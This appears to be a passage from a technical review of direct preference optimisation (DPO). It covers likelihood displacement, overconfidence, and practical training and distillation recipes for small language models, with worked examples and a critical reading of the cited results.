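Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of every answer in the training pairs. The corrections are used only in the loss, and a penalty restricts them to values that would not change the direction in which RLHF moves the weights. In the example, the middle and best answers must receive the same correction. That correction accounts for their wins over the worst answer, so θ only has to fit the best answer's wins over the middle one. βθ comes out at −0.5 as long as all three pairs appear in the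 data, however often each one appears.

At β = 1 this gives the best answer a probability of 51%, still short of RLHF's 66%. The argument for AuxDPO relies on an approximation that holds when the trained model stays close to the reference model, as it does at large β. At β = 10 the two methods nearly agree, with θ at −0.050 and −0.053.

Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on models with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave the better of two answers a higher score, using exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and a test for reward models (RewardBench 2). AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, though IPO beat both in one of them. The gaps were widest when the training and test data differed. After training on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from several models rated by GPT-4, the 0.6-billion model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 8% with DPO and rose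 by 18% with AuxDPO. When the 8-billion model wrote its own answers to the exam questions, it got 25% right before training on UltraFeedback, 27% after training with DPO and 39% after training with AuxDPO.

The theorem covers every model with fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and answer. That includes the largest models in existence, so the theorem does not imply that small models are affected most. The experiments do not settle the question either. With UltraFeedback training, AuxDPO's lead on RewardBench 2 was 18 points at 8 billion parameters, 29 at 1 billion and 27 at 0.6 billion. With training on RewardBench 2 itself, the lead was 11, 9 and 10 points respectively. The models also came from different series, so size was not the only difference between them.

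There is also reason to doubt that capacity limits an ordinary training run. RewardBench 2 has about 1,900 prompts, and the smallest model has 600 million weights, which is probably enough to give a few thousand labelled answers almost any rewards. Limited capacity would then mainly affect how the rewards carry over to other prompts and answers, and AuxDPO's gains might partly have another cause. Training only a small added part of a large model could restrict the rewards more than training all of a small model.

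A different response is to give less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, as *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does. DPO's gradient gives these pairs the most weight, yet earlier research found that training rarely corrects them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test with a correction for answer length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 54.7% of comparisons with FocalPO, against 48.2% with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved by only about two points. The study did not test whether limited capacity made the wrongly ranked pairs hard to learn.

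### A loss that depends only on a gap

In the example with answers A, B and C, the comparisons covered every possible answer, so the win rates determined all three probabilities. An ordinary dataset labels only two of the many possible answers to each prompt. The loss depends on how much the ratio of those two answers' probabilities has changed from the reference model, and many different policies produce the same change.

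Suppose the reference gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 0.10 each, and β is 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.517 |
| Policy 2 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.898 | 0.517 |
| Policy 3 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.847 | 0.517 |

All three policies make the chosen answer 50 times as probable as the rejected one, so their losses are identical. But Policy 1 has halved the probability of the chosen answer and moved 0.149 of the probability to answers that nobody labelled, which is called likelihood displacement. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In either case, someone aiming at exact probabilities would miss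 the target.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that an optimiser can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by lowering only the rejected answer's probability. When they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell, the rejected one faster. To make the effect visible, they trained on 1% of a dataset for 100 passes, far more than usual, and they ran each method only once.

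### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues tested DPO with prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, using one preferred and one dispreferred single-word answer. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In Gemma-2B, "No" also became less likely, but its probability fell only from 0.65 to 0.44. Some drops were harmless. For example, Llama-3-8B lost almost all its probability for "Yes" when trained to prefer it to "No", but much of this went to other spellings, such as lower-case "yes". The drop did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

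The cause lies in the inner products that produce the logits. DPO moves the vector for the preceding text in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose token vectors have only one dimension, agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so the text's vector moves towards agreement. A step of size 1 changes the logits by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the same thing can happen when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, because subtraction removes much of what they share.

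For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the vectors that the model computes at each position of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score predicts displacement, a fall in the chosen answer's probability. Researchers sorted UltraFeedback by this score, took five groups of 512 pairs and trained on each group separately. Ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more probable. Similarity of wording, which earlier work had blamed for displacement, did not predict it.

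They also trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models had generated themselves. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Although the training aimed only to make the models refuse, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace displacement to a different feature of the pairs, which is that the rejected answer was already improbable. When an optimiser lowers the probability of one token, the softmax changes the probabilities of all the others, and most of the gain goes to the token that was already the most probable. They call this the *squeezing effect*. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.80, the chosen token 0.10, another token 0.09 and the rejected token 0.01. A gradient step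 of size 1 against the rejected token raises the most probable token to 0.89 and cuts the chosen token to 0.055. If the rejected token had started at 0.31 and the most probable token at 0.50, the same step would have cut the chosen token only to 0.093.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. When the two answers are single tokens after the same text, and the logits can move independently, the side effects of the two pushes cancel exactly and the chosen token gains probability. The experiments with "No" and "Never" therefore need the explanation based on similar vectors. Longer answers diverge after their first different token, so later pushes against the rejected answer have no matching push at the same position. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than in their single-token analysis.

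They tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both became less probable. To find where the probability went, they tracked the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, so probability had moved to the tokens the model already favoured, regardless of the preference data.

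The two accounts suggest different ways to choose training pairs. When another model or a person wrote the pairs, the rejected answers are often unlikely under the model being trained, so squeezing is a reason to sample pairs from that model instead. But the refusal experiment used pairs sampled this way and still produced severe displacement. Sampling from the model makes the rejected answer more likely, but it can also make the two answers more alike.

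Later work extends both ideas. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, links squeezing to rejected answers that the model can already easily tell apart from the preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the remaining push against the rejected answer can still be large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to steep curvature of the loss in certain directions, and changes the optimiser to compensate. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern in which answers that were already improbable lose a disproportionate amount of probability.

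### Keeping the chosen answer probable

The simplest remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the rates again. But this remedy discards at least 85% of the pairs, and two later papers argue that such pairs are still useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and introduces them through a curriculum, which did better than two modified losses on an 8-billion-parameter model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that an ambiguous pair can carry useful information even if a loss based on the gap handles it badly.

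Ren and Sutherland ran supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. This made the model slightly worse at first. But after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to those of a model trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60%.

Other remedies change the loss, but they discourage policy 1 from the table only if the added terms have enough weight. DPO+NLL, a common one, adds the supervised loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a weight α. The combined loss rises under policy 1, and so discourages it, only if α is above about 0.25. Cho and colleagues warn that at a common setting, with α at 1 and β at 0.1, the added term pushes the chosen answer's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. In their small Qwen model, it drove the probabilities of chosen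 answers towards 100% and far from the reference. DPO-Positive applies a penalty whenever the chosen answer falls below its reference probability. Its loss rises under policy 1 only if the penalty's weight exceeds about 5.6.

The same paper proposes Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference values. With equal shares, policy 1 would count the rejected answer as 0.0505 instead of 0.001, and the loss would rise slightly, from 0.6931 to 0.6936. The paper proves that, with equal shares and a dataset of one pair, the chosen answer cannot fall below half its reference probability as long as the loss keeps falling. On a test of following precise instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 on the 0.5-billion model, against 25.3 for DPO, and 74.3 against 72.7 on a 7-billion model. But with a single pair, minimising its loss gives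 the chosen answer a probability of 1, so it would not preserve a target that divides probability among several answers.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1, which weakens the push against it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - f\, \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

They prove that the change in the chosen answer's log-probability after one step of this loss differs from the change after one step of DPO by an amount proportional to $1-f$ and to the overlap between the two answers' gradients. The overlap was positive for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, so a lower $f$ usually gives the chosen answer a higher log-probability than DPO would. However, it also narrows the gap between the answers, and the model orders fewer pairs correctly. Displacement can still occur.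 At $f$ = 0.95, policy 1 would still reduce the loss to 0.526, and it would stop being an improvement only if $f$ were below about 0.15. Values of $f$ above 1 can damage the model. At $f$ = 1.05, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model soon produced unreadable text.

With DPO-Shift at $f$ = 0.95, the Llama model's perplexity on the chosen answers in the test data was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Lower perplexity means the answers are more probable. The benefit to the model's own answers is less clear. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried 16 fixed or changing values of $f$ and scored the results on MT-Bench, a chat test judged by a model. DPO-Shift beat DPO with seven of them on Llama 3-8B, but with only three on Qwen 2-7B. DPO-Shift did better against DPO in their separate win-rate test, but the judge in that test also had to reward closeness to the dataset's reference answer.

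*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) starts further back and replaces the KL penalty from which DPO's loss follows.

### Probabilities that become too extreme

Training can also move too much probability to the right answer. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, studied whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability of the selected option divided by the total for all valid options. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

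Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and tested it on seven tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
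| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO makes models overconfident, but their results are weak evidence for this. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning and was overconfident before DPO. DPO reduced its calibration error, which they attribute to better accuracy, but left most of the problem in place. The model was much less well calibrated after DPO than after SFT. The drop in AUROC came almost entirely from school arithmetic, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average for the other six tasks barely changed.

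The theory predicts overconfidence when the labels record only which answer is correct. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is correct for 70% of them. SFT on the correct answers would teach it to say "yes" with a probability of 70%. In preference pairs built from the same questions, "yes" wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of 0.85. At the DPO optimum, the log-odds of "yes" differ from the reference model's by that gap divided by β. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%, the optimal probability of "yes" is 70% at β = 1 but 99.98% at β = 0.1.

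Training can miss a spread-out target in the same way. For example, a target of 20%, 70% and 10% for answers A, B and C can be lost if the labels always favour B, or if the trainer built them for a larger β than the one used in training. Xie and colleagues did not test such targets. Their tasks had correct answers, and they measured confidence in those answers rather than the variety of a model's output.

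As a remedy, they propose ending with a short SFT stage on correct answers that the model has generated itself. On school arithmetic, SFT with the dataset's original solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT with the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. They applied this stage to the released Qwen3-4B, not to their DPO-trained version, so its effect after DPO is an extrapolation. For a spread-out target, the training answers would also have to appear in the intended proportions, because SFT reproduces the frequencies in its data.

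A higher sampling temperature can undo some of the sharpening. In the yes-or-no example at β = 0.1, a temperature of 10 would restore 70% exactly, but it would ruin any longer text by making implausible tokens far too likely. For short answers, a trainer can check the result by sampling the same prompt many times. If an answer's true probability is 70%, its share of 400 samples will usually be within about five percentage points of that.

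## How is a small model trained with preference pairs, and how much does it gain?

A DPO run starts with supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model usually becomes the reference policy, so it should already give good answers a reasonable probability. This stage can also account for much of the final improvement. In *daDPO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on answers from the 7-billion version. Its win rate rose from 65.5% to 74.4% on the first version of AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. DPO then added 4.5 percentage points.

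### From prompts to pairs

The trainer next collects at least two answers to each prompt, from the model itself, a larger *teacher* model or people. A pair is *on-policy* if both answers come from the model being trained, but strictly so only until the model's weights change. Zhang and colleagues, for example, sampled their student model's answers before the supervised stage, so the answers were already somewhat out of date when DPO began.

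People, a judge model or a reward model can then label the answers. For some tasks a short program is enough, for example one that checks whether JSON parses or marks looping outputs as rejected. Zhang and colleagues skipped labelling and assumed the teacher's answer was always better.

Many labels in public preference datasets are doubtful. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, rescored five of these datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the chosen answer outscored the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Reward models also make mistakes, so the other pairs are not all mislabelled, but they are sensible candidates for removal. The researchers filtered and combined the five datasets into a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on the mixture did better on key benchmarks.

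### Settings and monitoring

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.03 to 0.1. The table adds settings from three other studies. Those from *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) are for the larger models used as teachers. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

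| Study | β | Learning rate | Pairs per step | Steps per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | about 55 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | about 1,560 |
| Feng and Yang | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | about 2,210 |

Learning rates for DPO are low, and Gao and colleagues used a rate 40 times as high for supervised fine-tuning. Feng and Yang tried β at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and accuracy on their classification task varied by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of β matters far more when the goal is exact probabilities, because the same labels imply a different target at each value of β.

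Neither one-sided labels nor the loss shows when to stop training, so the trainer needs other measurements. Plotting the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately reveals likelihood displacement. If both curves fall, probability is moving to answers outside the pairs, and the trainer should sample the model to find out what those answers are.

A second check is the win rate on prompts that were not in the training data. Gao and colleagues used a reward model to score answers to such prompts at several points in training and kept the highest-scoring version. This selection favours whatever that reward model scores highly, so a different judge should do the final evaluation.

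Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, so output length also needs watching. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. DPO raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 32.9% to 34.4%, but the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long, fell from 16.4% to 15.0%. The standard deviations are about 1.7 points, so neither change is clear on its own, but together they suggest that any gain came from longer answers. One variant, which stopped training on an answer once its implicit reward had passed a fixed margin, had a win rate of 36.0% and a length-controlled win rate of 17.1%. Yao and colleagues did little tuning, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

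### Chosen answers matter most

Pan and colleagues tested the effects of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of those answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

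| Quality of the answer that varied | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer varied, chosen always the best | 36.5% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 33.6% | – |
| Chosen answer varied, rejected always the worst | – | 25.8% | 26.7% | 30.9% | 36.5% |

Changing the chosen answer moved the result by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. Both figures are averages of three runs. The pattern was similar but weaker on a second dataset with 4,603 prompts. Training on low-quality chosen answers also did harm there, cutting the model's score for following precise instructions from 74.3 to 66.5.

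Improving the chosen answers helped more than widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant. Widening the gap by pairing the same chosen answers with worse rejected ones added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Pan and colleagues also derive the optimum for a dataset in which the chosen answers follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected answers independently follow $\pi_l$:

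$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They use this formula to explain why the chosen answers matter more, but the formula is symmetric. Halving an answer's frequency among the rejected answers has the same effect as doubling it among the chosen ones. They also argue that two rejected distributions can lead to similar policies even if they differ greatly where chosen answers are rare. That is plausible, but the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

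A simpler explanation is that much of the gain in these experiments came from imitating the best answers. When Pan and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the best answers alone, the model reached 35.8%, close to the 36.5% from DPO with the best and worst answers. A version of DPO that sampled fresh rejected answers from the model throughout training reached 37.6%. Pan and colleagues prove that, when β is small, this version follows nearly the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

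All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward model that ranked the answers may reward the same traits as the AlpacaEval judge. The results also measure general chat quality, and the rejected answers may matter more when the goal is to remove one specific error, because they show the model what to avoid.

### The model, a teacher or people

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on chosen answers it had generated itself. For each prompt, they sampled several answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The resulting model beat one trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs in 52.7% of comparisons, and in 58.6% after a second round with fresh samples. The first margin is small, but the method requires no teacher model or human labels.

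The method is limited to models that can already produce a good answer. Kim and colleagues prove that a step of DPO raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more often in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict. In their theorem, an answer that never appears in the pairs keeps exactly the same probability, but this holds only if training can adjust every answer independently. In a real network, answers share weights, so training can change the probability of such an answer indirectly. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. With many pairs, these side effects added up, and many chosen answers became less probable.

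Pan and colleagues mixed a small share of on-policy data into pairs from other sources. With 10% of rejected answers sampled from the model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

A teacher can provide answers that the student would rarely or never find by itself, but the student may not be able to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student with teachers of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter teacher gave the best result. They suggest that the smallest teacher's answers were not reliably better than the student's, while the largest teacher's distribution was too far from the student's.

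No study here compares human and machine labels on the same answers. The nearest evidence comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who trained two models on each of five datasets with identical settings. HelpSteer, which has human ratings, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 50.4. UltraFeedback, which has ratings from GPT-4, raised it to 51.4. But HelpSteer is smaller and has more badly written prompts, so the difference may have nothing to do with who gave the ratings.

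The subject of the pairs had a clearer effect. Training on only programming pairs raised the same model's score on a coding test from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

### Gains by model size

Gao and colleagues compare three models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10. DPO raised the average rating by 0.34 for Mistral-7B and 0.07 for Danube2-1.8B, but lowered it by 0.02 for Danube3-500M. They attribute the smaller models' weaker results to their limited capacity.

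Their full results are less tidy. They trained two more small models and used two datasets, DPO-MIX-7K and HelpSteer2.

| Model | Rating before DPO | Change with DPO-MIX-7K | Change with HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.54 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3.29 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Danube2-1.8B | 3.80 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.26 | +0.03 | +0.25 |

On the DPO-MIX-7K pairs, LLaMA-2-7B gained less than a model one seventh its size. Mistral-7B, which is about the same size as LLaMA-2-7B, gained ten times as much. More supervised training on the same data helped LLaMA-2-7B much more, raising its rating to 4.70.

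Most of these changes are also too small to interpret. MT-Bench averages 160 ratings, so if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.16. Giving both models the same questions removes part of that noise. Gao and colleagues report no error bars.

### GPT-2 on two tasks

Feng and Yang studied a much smaller model. Their first task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They had 283,011 training examples, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

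| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 supervised passes, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 supervised passes, then DPO | 90.05% |

DPO's gain over supervised training alone was 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 of the 40,430 examples in the development set, which is held out for comparing settings. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and used those same examples to pick the best training pass, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

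DPO without any supervised start did almost as well, which is unusual. Feng and Yang point out that the preference signal here closely resembles the supervised one. For the loss printed in their paper, which has no reference policy, the resemblance is exact up to a factor. With only two labels, the supervised loss depends on the gap between their logits:

$$-\log P(\text{correct}) = -\log \sigma(z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}})$$

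The printed DPO loss is $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}})\big)$. This is the supervised loss with the gap between $z_{\text{correct}}$ and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ multiplied by β, so the task could hardly show an advantage from preference training.

Feng and Yang also compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to frozen weights. LoRA reached 87.70% with supervised training and 88.48% after DPO. Full fine-tuning was ahead by 2.2 and 1.6 points, and both gaps were larger than the gain from DPO under either method. LoRA saved memory but no time on their hardware. The amount of data mattered most. In a separate comparison of supervised runs, accuracy rose from 78.7% with 2,830 examples to 88.7% with the full set.

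The second task was to continue a Shakespeare sonnet after its first three lines. Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen answer and the model's was the rejected one. The score, chrF, measures how many short character sequences the output shares with the original.

| How the pairs were built | Pairs | chrF after DPO | Change from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the sonnets used in supervised training | 97 | 41.94 | +0.19 |
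| From sonnets kept out of supervised training | 65 | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| As in the second row, with five rejected answers per prompt | 325 | 41.46 | 0 |

In the third version, the model performed best before DPO. Using five times as many pairs from the same 65 prompts did not help. The gains are no larger than the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.28 for the supervised model. The development set also had only 12 poems. ChrF is an odd measure for this task, because a good sonnet that differs from Shakespeare's would score badly.

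### A larger model's distribution as the target

A trainer often wants a small model to behave like a larger one, the teacher, so the target is the teacher's distribution. By the formula from Pan and colleagues, the optimum is exactly that distribution if the chosen answers come from the teacher, the rejected ones come from the reference policy, and β is 1, because the reference probabilities then cancel.

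The example with answers A, B and C confirms this. The reference model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the teacher now supplies the target of 20%, 70% and 10%. The probability that a pair has B as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In pairs between A and B, B is therefore chosen seven times out of eight, as the target requires at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same pairs would raise B's probability to 99.99%. With the usual settings, this kind of training exaggerates the difference between teacher and student.

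The recipe also needs enough random samples to estimate the teacher's proportions. A trainer with access to the teacher's weights can use the teacher's probabilities directly, as daDPO and ADPA do.

#### daDPO: two reference policies

Zhang and colleagues add a second KL penalty to the objective behind DPO, which holds the student close to the teacher as well as to the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta_1 D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta_2 D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{te}})$$

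The optimum is a weighted geometric average of the two distributions, tilted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_1+\beta_2}}\; \pi_{\text{te}}(y)^{\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1+\beta_2}}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta_1+\beta_2)}$$

With equal weights and no reward, the example would end at 38% for A, 51% for B and 11% for C, which is between the reference and teacher distributions.

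In practice, the teacher and the student each answered 49,839 prompts with greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers and kept a copy as the reference. The teacher then computed the probability of each token in both answers, and adding the logarithms gave the log-probability of each whole answer. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the teacher's answer minus that of the student's answer, under whichever model the subscript names. The loss is

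$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta_1(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}) + \beta_2(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{te}})\big)\right]$$

In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Here the starting weight is $\sigma\big(\beta_2(\Delta_{\text{te}} - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$, so training concentrates on pairs where the teacher's gap in favour of its own answer is much larger than the reference's. If the teacher's gap is larger by 20 and $\beta_2$ is 0.1, the starting weight is 0.88.

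This uses only the teacher's probabilities for two answers per prompt, which are a small part of its distribution. The teacher's answer is also always the preferred one, so the student does not converge to the formula's optimum.

| Training stage | Qwen2.5-0.5B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-1.5B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.65 | 37.8% | 5.28 | 65.5% |
| Supervised on teacher's answers | 3.71 | 41.2% | 5.36 | 74.4% |
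| Then DPO | 3.72 | 42.3% | 5.97 | 78.9% |
| Or then daDPO | 3.80 | 45.1% | 6.10 | 81.5% |

The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 7.42 and 93.1%. On 300 prompts like those in training, GPT-4o rated the 1.5-billion-parameter student above this teacher 161 times and below it 119 times, with 20 ties. The paper's "14.0% win rate" is wins minus losses as a share of the 300 prompts. For the 0.5-billion-parameter student, the published score on this test does not match the published counts.

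daDPO's advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval is less than three points for both students, which is under two standard errors. Zhang and colleagues could choose from up to 12 combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for daDPO but only three values of β for DPO, which may explain part of the lead. daDPO adds a modest amount of computation, since the teacher has to score every pair but needs no gradients. The teacher and student can use different vocabularies because the method compares whole answers.

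#### ADPA: a score for every token

Gao and colleagues extract more from the teacher in *advantage-guided distillation for preference alignment* (ADPA). They first train the teacher itself with DPO and keep a copy from before that training. The student then writes an answer $\hat{y}$ to each prompt. At every position in this answer, both versions of the teacher compute probabilities for the next token. The change that DPO made to the teacher gives each possible token $v$ a score, its *advantage*:

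$$A(v) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}$$

A positive advantage means that preference training made the token more probable in the teacher. The student trains on the sum of two terms, an ordinary supervised loss on the dataset's chosen answer and a reward for giving probability to tokens with high advantages:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \gamma \sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})}$$

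DPO gets one label per pair of answers, while ADPA gets scores for many tokens at every position. To save storage, Gao and colleagues kept only the teacher's 50 most probable tokens.

However, ADPA does not train the student to match the teacher's distribution. Suppose DPO changed the teacher's probabilities for tokens A, B and C from 60%, 30% and 10% to 20%, 70% and 10%. The logarithms of the ratios are −1.10, 0.85 and 0. The second term is the average of these numbers weighted by the student's probabilities, so it is best when the student gives B 100%. Only the supervised term and the limited amount of training keep the student from reaching that extreme. When Gao and colleagues raised γ above 3, the student's scores fell.

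Their simpler method, *dual-constrained knowledge distillation* (DCKD), suits a trainer who wants to match probabilities. Alongside the supervised loss, it minimises the KL divergence from the DPO-trained teacher to the student at each token of both the chosen and the rejected answers. ADPA+ runs DCKD and then ADPA. The table gives MT-Bench ratings after training on DPO-MIX-7K.

| Student | DPO | DCKD | ADPA | ADPA+ |
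|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.02 |
| Danube2-1.8B | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.40 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.53 | 5.08 |

ADPA+ gave every student its highest rating, but the teachers' ratings, between 5.6 and 6.3, were still much higher. The improvement did not extend to arithmetic, where LLaMA-3.2-1B's score fell from 6.8% to 5.2%.

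The text on which the teachers compute their scores made a large difference. When Danube2-1.8B trained on positions from the teacher's answers instead of its own, it won only 30.5% of comparisons with the standard version. When it trained on positions from the dataset's rejected answers, it won 49.1%, almost matching the standard version. Gao and colleagues explain the first result by saying that a student should train on the kind of text it will produce in use, but the student did not write the rejected answers either.

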